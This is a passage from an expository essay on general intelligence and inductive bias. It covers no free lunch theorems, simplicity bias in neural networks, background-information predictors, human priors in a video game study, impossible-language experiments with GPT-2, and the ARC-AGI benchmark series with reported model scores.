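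These examples show that people learn some kinds of tasks better than others, largely because of evolution. They don't show how much of the world people are poorly suited to learn. Chollet's larger claim that people are unsuited to "the large majority of conceivable tasks" again counts all tasks equally, which he had just said does not describe our universe. People can also do some of the tasks he lists with aids. They multiply ten-digit numbers with a pencil, and mathematicians use algebra to prove theorems about four-dimensional shapes. Chollet grants in a footnote that tools and cooperation make people more general, but regards the gain as incremental.

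By this point, Chollet and Yudkowsky agreed on more than their exchange suggests. Both thought that a learner needs a prior, that the uniform average is irrelevant to our world, and that people perform well far outside the conditions in which they evolved. Chollet wrote that there is no reason in principle to treat human efficiency as an upper limit, and that someone might build a system with a wider scope than ours. They still disagreed about how to compare learners. Yudkowsky ranks them by the range of structured environments they could master. Chollet thinks such a ranking is meaningless until someone specifies which tasks matter, and he considers human tasks the only ones we can use for now.

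### Chollet's later views

Chollet wrote in 2017 that general intelligence does not exist, but he now runs a benchmark for it. He renamed his puzzles ARC-AGI, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* condenses his 2019 definition of intelligence into the question "how quickly can you learn new skills?" This version omits scope and priors, the parts that made the original a theory of limited generality.

Chollet's doubts about particular systems lasted longer. In 2024, when he helped launch a million-dollar prize for solving the ARC puzzles, he said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Francois Chollet* that people who expected large language models to lead to general intelligence were "confusing skill and intelligence". Models then began to do well on the first version of ARC. In 2025 Simon Willison's blog quoted him as saying that a system which passes it has "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some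 ability to solve unfamiliar problems. He also said that passing reveals little about how close the system is to a human being. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that simply making models larger had reached its limits, and that the field was moving towards systems that work out solutions to new problems.

More recently, Chollet has gone further and argued that humans already learn about as efficiently as any mind could. He expects machines to have faster processing, more working memory and perfect recall, but says people can get most of those benefits from computers, databases and notebooks. In the 2019 paper, by contrast, he saw no reason to treat human efficiency as a ceiling and described tasks on which people do worse than a one-line rule. Both positions could be true if people are close to the optimum only on the kinds of task they evolved for. But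 then a machine could still surpass them by learning the other kinds, and external tools would be little help to people who can't see the patterns in those tasks.

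## 2018 to 2026: why one kind of network learns many kinds of data

By the early 2020s, engineers were using transformers for text, images, speech and proteins, with few changes for each. Chollet had wanted designers to build in expectations about objects and agents, but a transformer starts without them. The no free lunch theorems imply that it must still have some bias that suits all these data. Several researchers have proposed that networks are biased towards simple functions, and that real data are simple in much the same sense.

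### What random weights compute

A network starts with random weights, which are far more likely to produce some functions than others. For example, a single unit can label the drug's four doses by multiplying each dose by one random number, adding another, and outputting 1 if the total is above zero. If both numbers come from the standard bell curve, the unit gives all four doses the same label 83% of the time, compared with 12.5% if all 16 possible labellings were equally likely. The labellings 0111 and 1000 each come up about 5% of the time. The other four that switch between 0 and 1 only once each come up 1% or 2% of the time, and those that switch more than once never do. A network with more units can produce all 16, but it produces 0101 only if several units happen to switch at the right doses.

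Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, argued that many kinds of network have a bias of this sort. Their parameter-function map is the rule that takes a network's weights to the function it computes. At most 1,000 functions can each have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, so about ten bits are enough to pick one of them out, given a description of the network that generates the list. That description is short, because a few lines of code can specify a network with any number of weights. Functions that random weights often produce must therefore be simple. In symbols,

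P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, K(f) is its complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network.

Valle-Pérez and his colleagues tested this on small networks with seven binary inputs. When they set the weights at random, some simple labellings of the 128 possible inputs came up repeatedly. There are 2¹²⁸ possible labellings, so if all were equally likely, the same one would practically never come up twice.

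The bound limits how often complex functions appear, but it does not guarantee that simple ones appear often. For example, the labelling 0101 is easy to describe, yet the single unit never produces it. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) studied such cases in machines much simpler than a universal computer. In one of these machines, complexity predicted with only 63% accuracy which outputs were more probable. The paper concludes that this somewhat weakens the argument for preferring simple hypotheses in the physical world.

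The preference for simple functions also has to be strong enough to offset how few of them there are. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions, so if each function's probability halves with every extra bit, every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the probability halved only with every two extra bits, functions of 60 bits would together be a million times as likely as functions of 20 bits, and nearly everything the network computed would look like noise. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023, published in *Nature Communications* in 2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues concluded that networks succeed because their bias just offsets the growth in the number of functions, and because real data have structure.

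A simple function in this sense can come from a very large network. In one set of experiments in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (2018), the network that did best on new data had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one that could fit the training data. A proof cited by Ebtekar and colleagues helps explain this. It shows that in a wide network, a disproportionately large share of all possible settings compute the same function as some much narrower network.

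The training method seems to matter less than the network's design. Goldblum and colleagues point to experiments in which networks did well on new data even though researchers had found their weights without the usual step-by-step training. They conclude that networks do well mainly because their design makes good solutions easy to reach.

### How a trained network compresses labels

A preference for simple functions helps only if real data are simple too. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by using trained networks to compress labels. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same 50,000 images, and the sender wants to transmit each image's label, which is one of ten categories. Sending the labels directly takes about 166,000 bits. The sender could instead transmit a trained network, followed by a code that corrects its predictions. If the network compresses to 60,000 bits and its log loss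 is half a bit per image, the whole message takes about 85,000 bits.

The general bound is

K(Y|X)/n ≤ CE/ln 2 + (K(p) + 2 log₂ K(p) + c)/n.

Here K(Y|X) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the labels Y when given the images X, n is the number of images, and p is the network. CE is the network's average log loss in natural logarithms, and dividing it by ln 2 converts it to bits. The term 2 log₂ K(p) covers the bits needed to mark where the network ends and the corrections begin, and c is a small constant.

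Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of two standard image collections, and of most of the tables they tried, to well below the length needed to list them directly. Labels without a pattern can almost never be compressed this much. The message in the example saves about 81,000 bits, and fewer than one in 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ random labellings could be shortened that much.

The same bound gives a new no free lunch theorem which, unlike Wolpert's, also covers the training examples. If the labels are random and there are enough data, then with high probability no classifier of limited size has a log loss much better than chance. A network can memorise 50,000 random labels, but it then needs about as many bits as the labels themselves.

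These results show that the data sets people use have structure that networks can find. The results are weaker evidence about the world as a whole, because researchers collect data where they expect a pattern and don't publish benchmarks of random data.

### Image networks on tables

Goldblum and colleagues gave convolutional networks data that were not images, to separate a general preference for simplicity from knowledge of images. They took tables on subjects such as airline delays and advertisement clicks, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these pictures have no special relation, so convolution's assumptions are useless or misleading. The networks still predicted the labels well.

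Goldblum and colleagues could also guarantee much of this accuracy in advance of any test. With probability 1 − δ, a network's error rate on new data exceeds its error rate on n training examples by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the length in bits of the compressed network. A network that compresses to 10,000 bits and trains on 100,000 rows has, with 95% confidence, an error rate at most 19 percentage points higher on new rows. With a million rows, the limit falls to 6 points. The network may have far more weights than there are rows, because the bound depends only on how far it can be compressed.

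The experiment shows that convolution restricts a network less than its design suggests. Convolution may still limit what a network learns from tables, because a guarantee that it learned something real does not show that it learned as much as a method designed for tables would have.

### Number sequences and untrained networks

Goldblum and colleagues next measured language models' preference for simplicity. They built number sequences from formulas that combine the number 2 and the position i by addition, multiplication and whole-number division. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the shortest code for a formula that produces it, and looked up the probability GPT-3 assigned to each sequence.

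The probability fell exponentially as complexity rose, much as in Solomonoff's predictor. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, gave simple sequences higher probabilities than much smaller versions did. But GPT-3 was trained on a large part of the internet, including many number sequences, so it could have learned this preference from human writing.

An untrained network cannot have learned a bias toward simple sequences from data, so the team generated sequences of ten binary symbols from copies of GPT-2 with random weights. They defined a sequence's complexity as the length of the block it repeats, so ten zeros have complexity 1 and 0101010101 has complexity 2. Simple sequences were again exponentially more likely, and training strengthened this bias. Across 100,000 sequences of 100 symbols, the untrained networks' output was also simpler on average than coin tosses.

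This result is narrower than the one for GPT-3. A network that tends to repeat itself favours short blocks, but many simple sequences, such as the square numbers, don't repeat. The experiment shows that a transformer has a useful bias before it sees any data, but it doesn't show how much of GPT-3's broader preference existed before training.

### Short programs that transformers miss

Goldblum and colleagues themselves describe the main exception. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation on each input, so there are many short programs it cannot carry out. Suppose a light starts off and someone flips the switch many times. A program that stores one bit can determine whether the light is on after any number of flips. A transformer that reads the whole list of flips at once has only a fixed number of layers, and may learn a shortcut that works for lists as long as those in training but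 fails on longer ones. Goldblum and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers learned such shortcuts, and others in which they failed on simple recursive problems, where a solution has to apply the same step to its own results.

Simplicity for a network is therefore closer to small circuit size than to short program length. A circuit for a million flips is much larger than a circuit for ten, although the same program handles both. Letting a model write out intermediate steps reduces the difference, because each step can use the result of the one before. Ebtekar and colleagues say it is not yet known whether the bias in networks extends to all short programs. If secure ciphers exist, it cannot extend to all of them in practice, because a cipher is also a short program.

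### Choosing among 100 million models

Engineers often take the no free lunch theorems to mean that someone has to examine each problem and choose a suitable learner. Goldblum and colleagues reply that the choice can be automatic. Suppose a program tries 100 million models and keeps the one that does best on 20,000 validation examples, which none of the models has trained on. One might expect the winner to owe its score mostly to luck. The bound used for tables says otherwise, if every model gets a prior probability of 10⁻⁸. With 99% confidence, the winner's error rate on new data exceeds its validation error by at most

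√((ln 10⁸ + ln 100) / 40,000) = √(23.03/40,000) = 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. Goldblum and colleagues print 3.4%, but their own formula gives 2.4%. The larger figure results from dividing by 20,000 instead of 40,000. The mistake does not harm their argument, since the true limit is tighter than the one they claim.

The gap is small because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models. With a trillion models, it would be only 2.8 points. The paper also says that tens of thousands of examples would be enough to choose among all models that fit in a very short program, and notes that someone has written a near state-of-the-art image network in 280 characters. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because for a program of that length, at eight bits per character, the bound on the gap is about 20 points with 20,000 examples. Lowering it to 2.4 points would take about 1.35 million examples.

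The calculation is consistent with Wolpert's result that choosing the best candidate is no better on average than choosing the worst, because it limits only the gap between a model's error rates on the validation set and on new data. It does not guarantee that either rate is low. If the labels had no pattern, all 100 million models would be wrong about half the time on the validation set, and the chosen model would be wrong about half the time on new data. The calculation also assumes that the new data come from the same source as the validation examples. An automatic search can find a good model if there is one among the candidates, but someone still has to decide which candidates to include.

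Goldblum and colleagues also combined a small convolutional network, which does better on small image collections, with a Vision Transformer, which does better on large ones. The combined model averages the two networks' outputs, and training penalizes it for relying on the transformer, so it relies on the transformer only when the data justify it. It did about as well as the better network on both small and large collections. This built-in preference for convolution, which the data can override, removed the need to choose a design by the amount of data. In the Google experiments, that amount had determined whether transformers or convolution did better.

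### Why past success does not justify a bias

Simplicity has worked for images, tables and text, but Wolpert and others have pointed out that inferring it will work on the next problem also needs a bias. Suppose a company tests ten drugs at four doses each and labels each result 0 or 1. For the first nine drugs, the label never falls as the dose rises. There are still 16 possible ways to label the tenth drug's results, and in only five of them does the label never fall. If all sets of results were equally likely at the start, the chance that the tenth drug follows the rule is 5/16, the same as before the first test.

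Ebtekar and colleagues prove the general result by treating each whole problem as a single input and its complete solution as the label. Learning which problems to expect then becomes an ordinary learning problem, so the original theorem applies. They also apply the result to evolution. In one example, each creature in an endless population is born with a fixed response to every number from 0 to 18, and dies if it responds to a test number with anything other than that number. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, the survivors answer those three correctly. If the first creatures had every possible set of responses in equal proportions, only one in 19 of the survivors will pass a test on a new number, which is no better than chance.

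Natural selection can therefore give an animal a prior only if the first variations were already uneven. Ebtekar and colleagues think they were, because molecules form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) extends the regress to any procedure for checking whether a way of modelling a problem is adequate, because the choice of procedure also needs a defence. It traces the argument to Hume and Goodman.

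Goldblum and colleagues explain well why networks succeeded on the data sets they examined, but because of the regress, they can predict success on future data sets only by making an assumption about them. Ebtekar and colleagues ask what the data are simple relative to. They take this question from Sterkenburg, who argues that every predictor favours what is simple in some language, which would make a preference for simplicity trivial. The GPT-3 results are not trivial in this way, because the researchers chose the language of formulas without looking at what the model favoured. But that language uses addition and multiplication as basic operations, which people chose because they are useful in our world.

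### Using what the learner already knows

Ebtekar and colleagues respond by asking whether anyone in the learner's position could have used a better method, rather than trying to show that the world is simple. They count a method as accessible if a short program can produce it from the information the learner already has. The length of a description depends on what its reader already has. Someone who wants to refer to the text of *Hamlet* could write out the whole play, send a compressed file, or give a short command that downloads it, but the title is enough for a reader who knows the play by heart.

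They define a learner's information vantage point, q, as everything the learner can look up. It might contain programming languages, scientific data and a snapshot of the internet. Their predictor, M^q, is Solomonoff's mixture, except that its programs can consult q. A method that would take millions of bits to write from scratch may need only a short command if q contains its code.

The main theorem compares M^q with any rival predictor on any data x. Let p be the rival's code and L the total log loss. The information that p has about x is the number of bits that the mixture would save by consulting p as well as q,

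I^q(p : x) = L(M^q, x) − L(M^(p,q), x).

The theorem states that

L(M^q, x) − L(rival, x) ≤ I^q(p : x) − I^p(q : x) + c,

where c is a constant that depends only on the reference machine. The last information term is what q would add for someone who already had p.

The proof starts with M^p, the mixture that has access only to p. M^p does at most c bits worse than the rival, because one of its short programs runs p. The regret of M^q relative to the rival is therefore at most c bits more than its regret relative to M^p. Comparing M^p and M^q with a third mixture that has access to both p and q gives the two terms on the right.

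Suppose M^q loses 600 bits on some data. It would lose 100 if it also had the rival's code, and a mixture with only the rival's code would lose 130. Adding the rival's code to the background information therefore gives 500 bits of information about the data, while adding the background information to the rival's code gives 30. The rival can beat M^q by at most the difference, 470 bits, plus the constant.

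The older limit on regret was the length of the rival's program. That length is a poor measure when the program includes a million random bits, which make it longer without improving its predictions. The new limit stays small in that case. It stays large, as it should, for a specialist whose program contains a million unseen labels, because those labels do improve its predictions.

A second theorem limits how much of this information anyone can create. If a program r writes the rival's code using q and any number of coin tosses, the expected information about x in that code is at most the length of r plus a constant. The chance of exceeding this limit by 20 bits is at most about one in a million. An engineer can give an AI system all the data she has, but if she is a computable process, she cannot invent a predictor that does much better than M^q with the same data.

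So M^q needs no assumption that the environment has structure. In a world of coin tosses it would predict badly, but so would every other accessible method. The case for using it rests instead on an assumption about the people and machines that might compete with it. This answers the regress only in a limited way, because someone who wants to know whether the next drug will be safe learns only that no accessible method would give much better forecasts.

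### What the background theorem leaves open

The choice of reference machine still has some effect under the theorem. Background information can include every known programming language, so M^q can use whichever suits the data, but it needs a pointer to that language. The pointer's length depends on the reference machine and on how q is arranged. Ebtekar and colleagues propose that people agree on a simple machine, which would keep the constant small. Sterkenburg's objection still applies to the remaining difference, but that difference is much smaller than the extra 10,000 bits an ordinary program needed in the earlier example.

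A learner's predictions also depend on whether past experience is in q or in the data. If the learner predicts a long run of zeros and then the next bit, its probability for a 1 approaches zero as the run gets longer. If the same zeros are in q and the prediction starts afresh, its probability for a 1 never falls below some fixed level, because the learner is compared with a predictor that always predicts 1 and has no earlier mistakes counted against it. Starting afresh protects a learner whose environment may have changed. But the limit on regret then applies to each fresh start separately, so the total regret over ten episodes could be ten times as large.

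The guarantee holds only for log loss. If a learner must predict 0 or 1 and is scored on its mistakes, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which M^q is wrong every time. One of the two rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time on that sequence, although neither contains any information about it. Such sequences are unlikely to occur naturally, but the theorem does not exclude them. The theorem also does not cover agents that can fall into traps.

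Nobody can compute M^q either. One can approximate it by running all programs at once and giving each n-bit program a 2⁻ⁿ share of the time. A rival with a 20-bit program would then run about a million times slower than on its own, and one with a 100-bit program would be too slow to be practical. Background information reduces this slowdown by making useful programs shorter. Ebtekar and colleagues cite earlier work in which Hutter and others trained a network on the output of random programs to imitate Solomonoff's predictor. But they call the evidence that modern AI systems resemble M^q preliminary and leave the trade-off between computing time and data to later work.

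### One exact meaning of "low-entropy"

Yudkowsky used "low-entropy" only informally. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, derive a learning guarantee from an exact kind of entropy, and it holds for models of any size or design. The Rényi entropy of a source that produces each possible example z with probability Q(z) is

H_α = ln(Σ Q(z)^α) / (1 − α).

Its exponential is an effective number of different examples, and α sets how much the rare ones count. If 10,000 examples are equally likely, the effective number is 10,000 for every α. If instead one example comes up half the time and 10,000 others share the rest equally, the effective number is 10,001 when α is 0 and about 5,100 when α is 1/2. As α approaches 1, the formula becomes ordinary Shannon entropy and the effective number approaches 200.

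Suzuki and Wang prove that the gap between a learner's error on new data and on its training data becomes small once it has enough training examples relative to the effective number. They also prove a no free lunch theorem for uneven sources, which shows that learning can require about as many examples as the effective number. The first result covers any learner that always gives the same output for the same examples, whatever their order. It assumes independent examples and a bounded loss, and does not yet cover the randomised training methods that most networks use.

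It requires a very large amount of data. For a source with 10,000 equally likely examples and an error rate between 0 and 1, ten million draws would show the learner each example about 1,000 times. Even then, Suzuki and Wang's formula limits the gap only to about 20 percentage points, with 97% confidence. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per character, so the effective number of 100-character passages is around 2¹⁰⁰, and no training set could be that large.

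Low entropy in this sense means that the examples have little variety, whereas Yudkowsky meant that a short description relates the future to the past. Suppose an environment chooses 128-bit numbers at random and labels each with its last bit. The Rényi entropy would be very high, but a learner that favours short programs would find the rule after a few dozen examples. Suzuki and Wang's guarantee assumes nothing about the learner's bias, so it requires the learner to see nearly all 2¹²⁸ numbers. A suitable bias reduces that requirement to a few dozen.

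Suzuki and Wang also use their theorem to explain why networks that fit random labels do badly on new data. Replacing ten fixed labels with random ones multiplies the effective number by ten, so the guarantee requires ten times as much data. This explains the failure only in part, because a weaker guarantee does not prove a larger error.

### Whether generality needs a task distribution

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that the search for a general learner is misconceived unless someone first specifies which tasks matter and how often each occurs. He defines artificial general intelligence as a list of conditions, such as breadth, transfer between tasks and robustness, all relative to a distribution of tasks and a resource budget. He proves that the same agent can meet the conditions under one distribution and fail them under another.

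The proof takes one task the agent does well and one it does worse, then puts all the weight on the first and afterwards all of it on the second. The proof is correct, but the same argument applies to a school exam, because any average depends on what goes into it. It does not show that agents' abilities differ much across the distributions anyone cares about.

Majumdar also claims that every statement about general learning presupposes a structured distribution of tasks. The theorem about M^q is a counterexample, because it holds for each individual sequence of data. It needs no distribution because it guarantees only that no accessible rival will do much better than M^q. Majumdar is right about guarantees that a learner will do well, which do require an assumption about its tasks.

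His result about fragility is weaker than he says. He states that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution of tasks can make an agent stop counting as general, but his proof works only for changes larger than the failure rate the definition allows. If the definition allows failure on 5% of tasks and an agent fails on 1%, just over 4% of the weight has to move to tasks it cannot do before it stops counting as general.

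## 2018 to 2026: people and models in unfamiliar environments

Majumdar's proof shows that an agent can stop counting as general when its tasks change, but not how much a real learner loses. To measure that, researchers have tested people playing video games and language models learning artificial languages. They change the environment so that the learner's usual assumptions fail, keep the underlying problem the same, and see how much longer learning takes. Chollet's ARC puzzles do roughly the opposite, keeping the assumptions that people share and changing the problem each time.

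### A video game without familiar objects

For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues built a game in which the player fetches a key and takes it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. Players received no instructions, and the only reward came at the door. The researchers then made new versions, most of which changed only how things looked, so the layout and the shortest route stayed the same. They recruited 120 people online for each version, and nobody played more than once.

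| Version | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Screen turned sideways, so things fall across it | about 3 | – |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 | – |
| Ladders that need alternating left and right presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks instead of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
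| Platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Decoy blocks that hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual clues hidden | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When both were drawn as plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Players lost even more time when they could not tell objects from background, or could not assume that things that look alike behave alike, so these general assumptions helped them more than knowing what keys and spikes are for.

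Babies seem to acquire the general assumptions first. At two months they expect an object to move as a connected whole, and at three to five months they begin to group things by similarity. They don't recognise particular objects quickly until 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues point out that this order matches the assumptions' order of importance in their game. The match is suggestive, but they ranked only four assumptions, two of which were about equally important, so a random ranking would match the babies' order one time in twelve.

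With all the clues hidden, players moved almost at random. Many gave up, even after the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and many of those who stayed said they could finish only by memorising the game. If the average time of 20 minutes covers only people who finished, it understates how hard the game was.

The redrawn game is about as compressible as the original, because the new pictures add little to the shortest program that runs it. Both are low-entropy environments in Yudkowsky's sense. Yet people took 11 times as long to solve the redrawn one, so its compact description did not make it easy for them. They could still learn it, and reversing the arrow keys slowed them by only about a minute. This somewhat supports Yudkowsky's view that people can adapt to unfamiliar controls, although four reversed keys are much simpler to control than an octopus's arms.

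Dubey and colleagues also tested a reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards, and gave it a bonus for reaching situations it could not yet predict. The main game was too large for it, so they used a smaller one. Forty people finished the small game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 inputs. Another forty, playing a version without recognisable objects, needed two minutes and 6,500 inputs. The program took about four million inputs on each version. People therefore took about twice as long when they could not use some of their assumptions, but the program still needed about 600 times as many inputs as they did.

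In further versions of the small game, decoys and disguised platforms did not significantly affect the program, but making similar things look different nearly doubled the number of inputs it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this increase to the assumptions built into its convolutional network. The program was hard to disrupt mainly because it had few assumptions for the changes to violate, but having so few also meant it needed millions of extra inputs.

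Assumptions can also stop people from looking for something better. In another small game, a robot could walk straight to a princess or explore space that looked empty but contained hidden rewards. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went directly to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. Like AIXI with a dogmatic prior, the players never saw the evidence that their assumption was wrong.

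### Languages that no human speaks

The linguist Noam Chomsky has long argued that children learn languages quickly because they are born with a universal grammar, which restricts the languages they can learn. In 2023 he, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in the *New York Times* that programs like ChatGPT learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". If so, we could learn little from the success of language models about how humans learn to speak. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues found that Chomsky and others who claimed that models learn both kinds of language equally well cited only one experiment, which Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers had carried out in 2020 on an older kind of network.

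Kallini and colleagues took about 100 million words of English, meant to match the amount a child hears, and made 12 impossible languages by altering every sentence according to a rule. They also made three controls with little or no alteration, then trained the smallest version of GPT-2 from scratch five times on each language. Some of their rules would change "The black cat sleeps on the old red sofa" as follows.

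| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Rearrange each group of three words in the same way | cat The black the sleeps on sofa old red |
| Put every other word first, then the rest | The cat on old sofa black sleeps the red |
| Reverse the sentence | sofa red old the on sleeps cat black The |
| Move the verb's ending four words later | The black cat sleep on the old red -s sofa |

They measured learning by perplexity, which is two to the power of the average log loss per token (a word or part of a word). A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

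English had the lowest perplexity throughout training. The language that shuffled each sentence at random was the hardest, followed by languages with one fixed shuffle for all sentences of a given length, and then those that shuffled words within groups of ten, five and three. Reversed sentences were only a little harder than their control, and moving the verb's ending made very little difference.

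All these changes except the random shuffle can be undone, so each sentence they produce is exactly as probable in the altered language as the original is in English. A predictor that knew the true probabilities would therefore lose the same number of bits on both. Solomonoff's predictor would lose only slightly more on the altered language, because a short program can make the change. So the differences come from GPT-2's bias. Kallini and colleagues think this is a bias towards information locality, which means that words that help to predict each other tend to be close together. Shuffling ten words at a time separates such neighbours more than shuffling three at a time, while reversing a sentence leaves them side by side.

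In a closer test of the verb endings, GPT-2 predicted them best when they came directly after the verb, though it also learned to predict them four words later. Kallini and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 is biased against rules that involve counting. But the later endings were also farther from the verb, and that distance alone might explain the result. The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the study does not compare its impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases.

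### Follow-up experiments

*Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test in 12 languages. In 11 of them, GPT-2 found the real language easier than all its shuffled versions at every stage of training. In Italian, swapping each pair of words made no significant difference. But real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were all harder for GPT-2 than English shuffled in groups of three. Millions of children learn Arabic, so how easily GPT-2 learns a language can't determine whether humans can learn it.

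Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, did not find even the first pattern. They applied six changes to each of nine languages, and the real language was easier than the altered version in 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. The real language was usually easier than a version with neighbouring words swapped, but in seven of the nine languages it was no easier than the fully reversed version.

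Several differences might explain the disagreement. Ziv and colleagues used Wikipedia, divided text into whole words, and left out the gradual start to training that Kallini's team had used. They admit that these choices could have changed the results, but argue that a real bias should show up despite them. Their evidence is weaker than the number of comparisons, 54, suggests. The computing time they report allows only one training run for each language version, while Kallini's team did five, and several comparisons share the same control. Many pairs also had almost identical results, so counting wins gives tiny differences the same weight as large ones.

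Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, made smaller changes to English and Japanese. For example, they gave English postpositions, as in "the house in", which are rare in languages where the verb comes before its object. The models often learned the altered versions more slowly but ended up about as good on some measures. Part of the delay may come from mistakes in the altered text. For one change to English, only 59% of the software's swaps were correct.

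*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports that GPT-2 had a final loss of 0.83 on a natural language, 1.63 on a version with an artificial negation rule and 1.81 on a reversed version. Kallini and colleagues also found that GPT-2 learned the natural language better, but their gap for the reversed language was much smaller. GPT-2's difficulty with reversal evidently depends a great deal on the training data and method.

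Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, argue that the languages that are hard for models to learn are uninformative. The random shuffle has no word order to learn, and a fixed shuffle for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once. They add that the no free lunch theorems already imply that a model must do badly on some languages. They think the important result is that models learn reversed languages easily, which a human-like learner should not do.

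They are right about the random shuffle. But the no free lunch theorems don't predict which languages will be hard, and the smooth increase in difficulty from groups of three words to groups of ten is evidence about GPT-2's bias. Their point about reversal is stronger, because it shows that a bias towards nearby words is too weak to exclude languages that no community has ever spoken.

It is less clear that people can't learn such languages. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), by some of Kallini's coauthors, points to a 2003 experiment in which Mariacristina Musso and others taught people an impossible variant of Italian. They learned it about as accurately and quickly as real Italian. But their brain activity during the task was different, and Ziv and colleagues note that some researchers take this as evidence for Chomsky's view. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* concludes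 that language learning needs biases, but that they can be mild preferences useful for many other tasks. The evidence so far on GPT-2 fits this conclusion better than Chomsky's claim that the model has no preference at all. It is harder to say whether the conclusion also fits children, because the people Musso taught already spoke a language.

### Puzzles built on core knowledge

Chollet designed ARC-AGI-1 (2019) to test what a learner can do with three or four examples, rather than the millions of sentences used in tests with artificial languages. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with at most 30 cells on a side. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The rule might be that every coloured block falls until it lands on something. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering earlier answers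 helps little.

The puzzles assume core knowledge, the expectations that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and others attribute to young infants. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, lists what its designers assume: objects persist, move, collide and hide one another; shapes can be symmetrical, rotated, connected or inside one another; things fall and bounce, and some pursue goals. The designers exclude letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". A solver therefore needs no schooling but does need something like the assumptions that Dubey and colleagues took away from their players.

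People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from ARC-AGI-1. In 2020 the best of 913 competing teams solved about 20% of the puzzles with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best score in the competition reached 53.5%, with programs that kept training on the examples in each puzzle before answering it. Language models improved sharply once they could reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles whose rules involve several steps, and people take about 300 seconds to solve one. The winning team that year scored 24%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2.

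Some of this progress may come from practice rather than better adaptation. A developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them until few of the test puzzles are unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* reports one sign of this. Google's Gemini 3 received grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, but in its reasoning it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses.

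### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, a player has up to five keys and may be able to undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and guess the goal. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The public can see 25 of the games, and another 110, which the designers deliberately made different, are reserved for testing.

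The designers checked whether a new game differed enough from existing ones by asking if one program could solve both it and an existing game while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar. This test applies the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity in practice, but it compares the games only with each other.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a fairly efficient person completes a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, up to a limit slightly above 100%. A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%. Later levels count more, and the first of five contributes a fifteenth of a game's score. A model that solved just the first level of every game, with three and a half times as many actions as the person, would score about 0.5%.

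ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed every level. The designers kept only the games that met this standard and sent the others back for changes, so the human figure could not have been lower than 100%.

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to revised results published in April. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in ARC Prize's own testing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another in September. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what it can remember between moves.

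### The model and its harness

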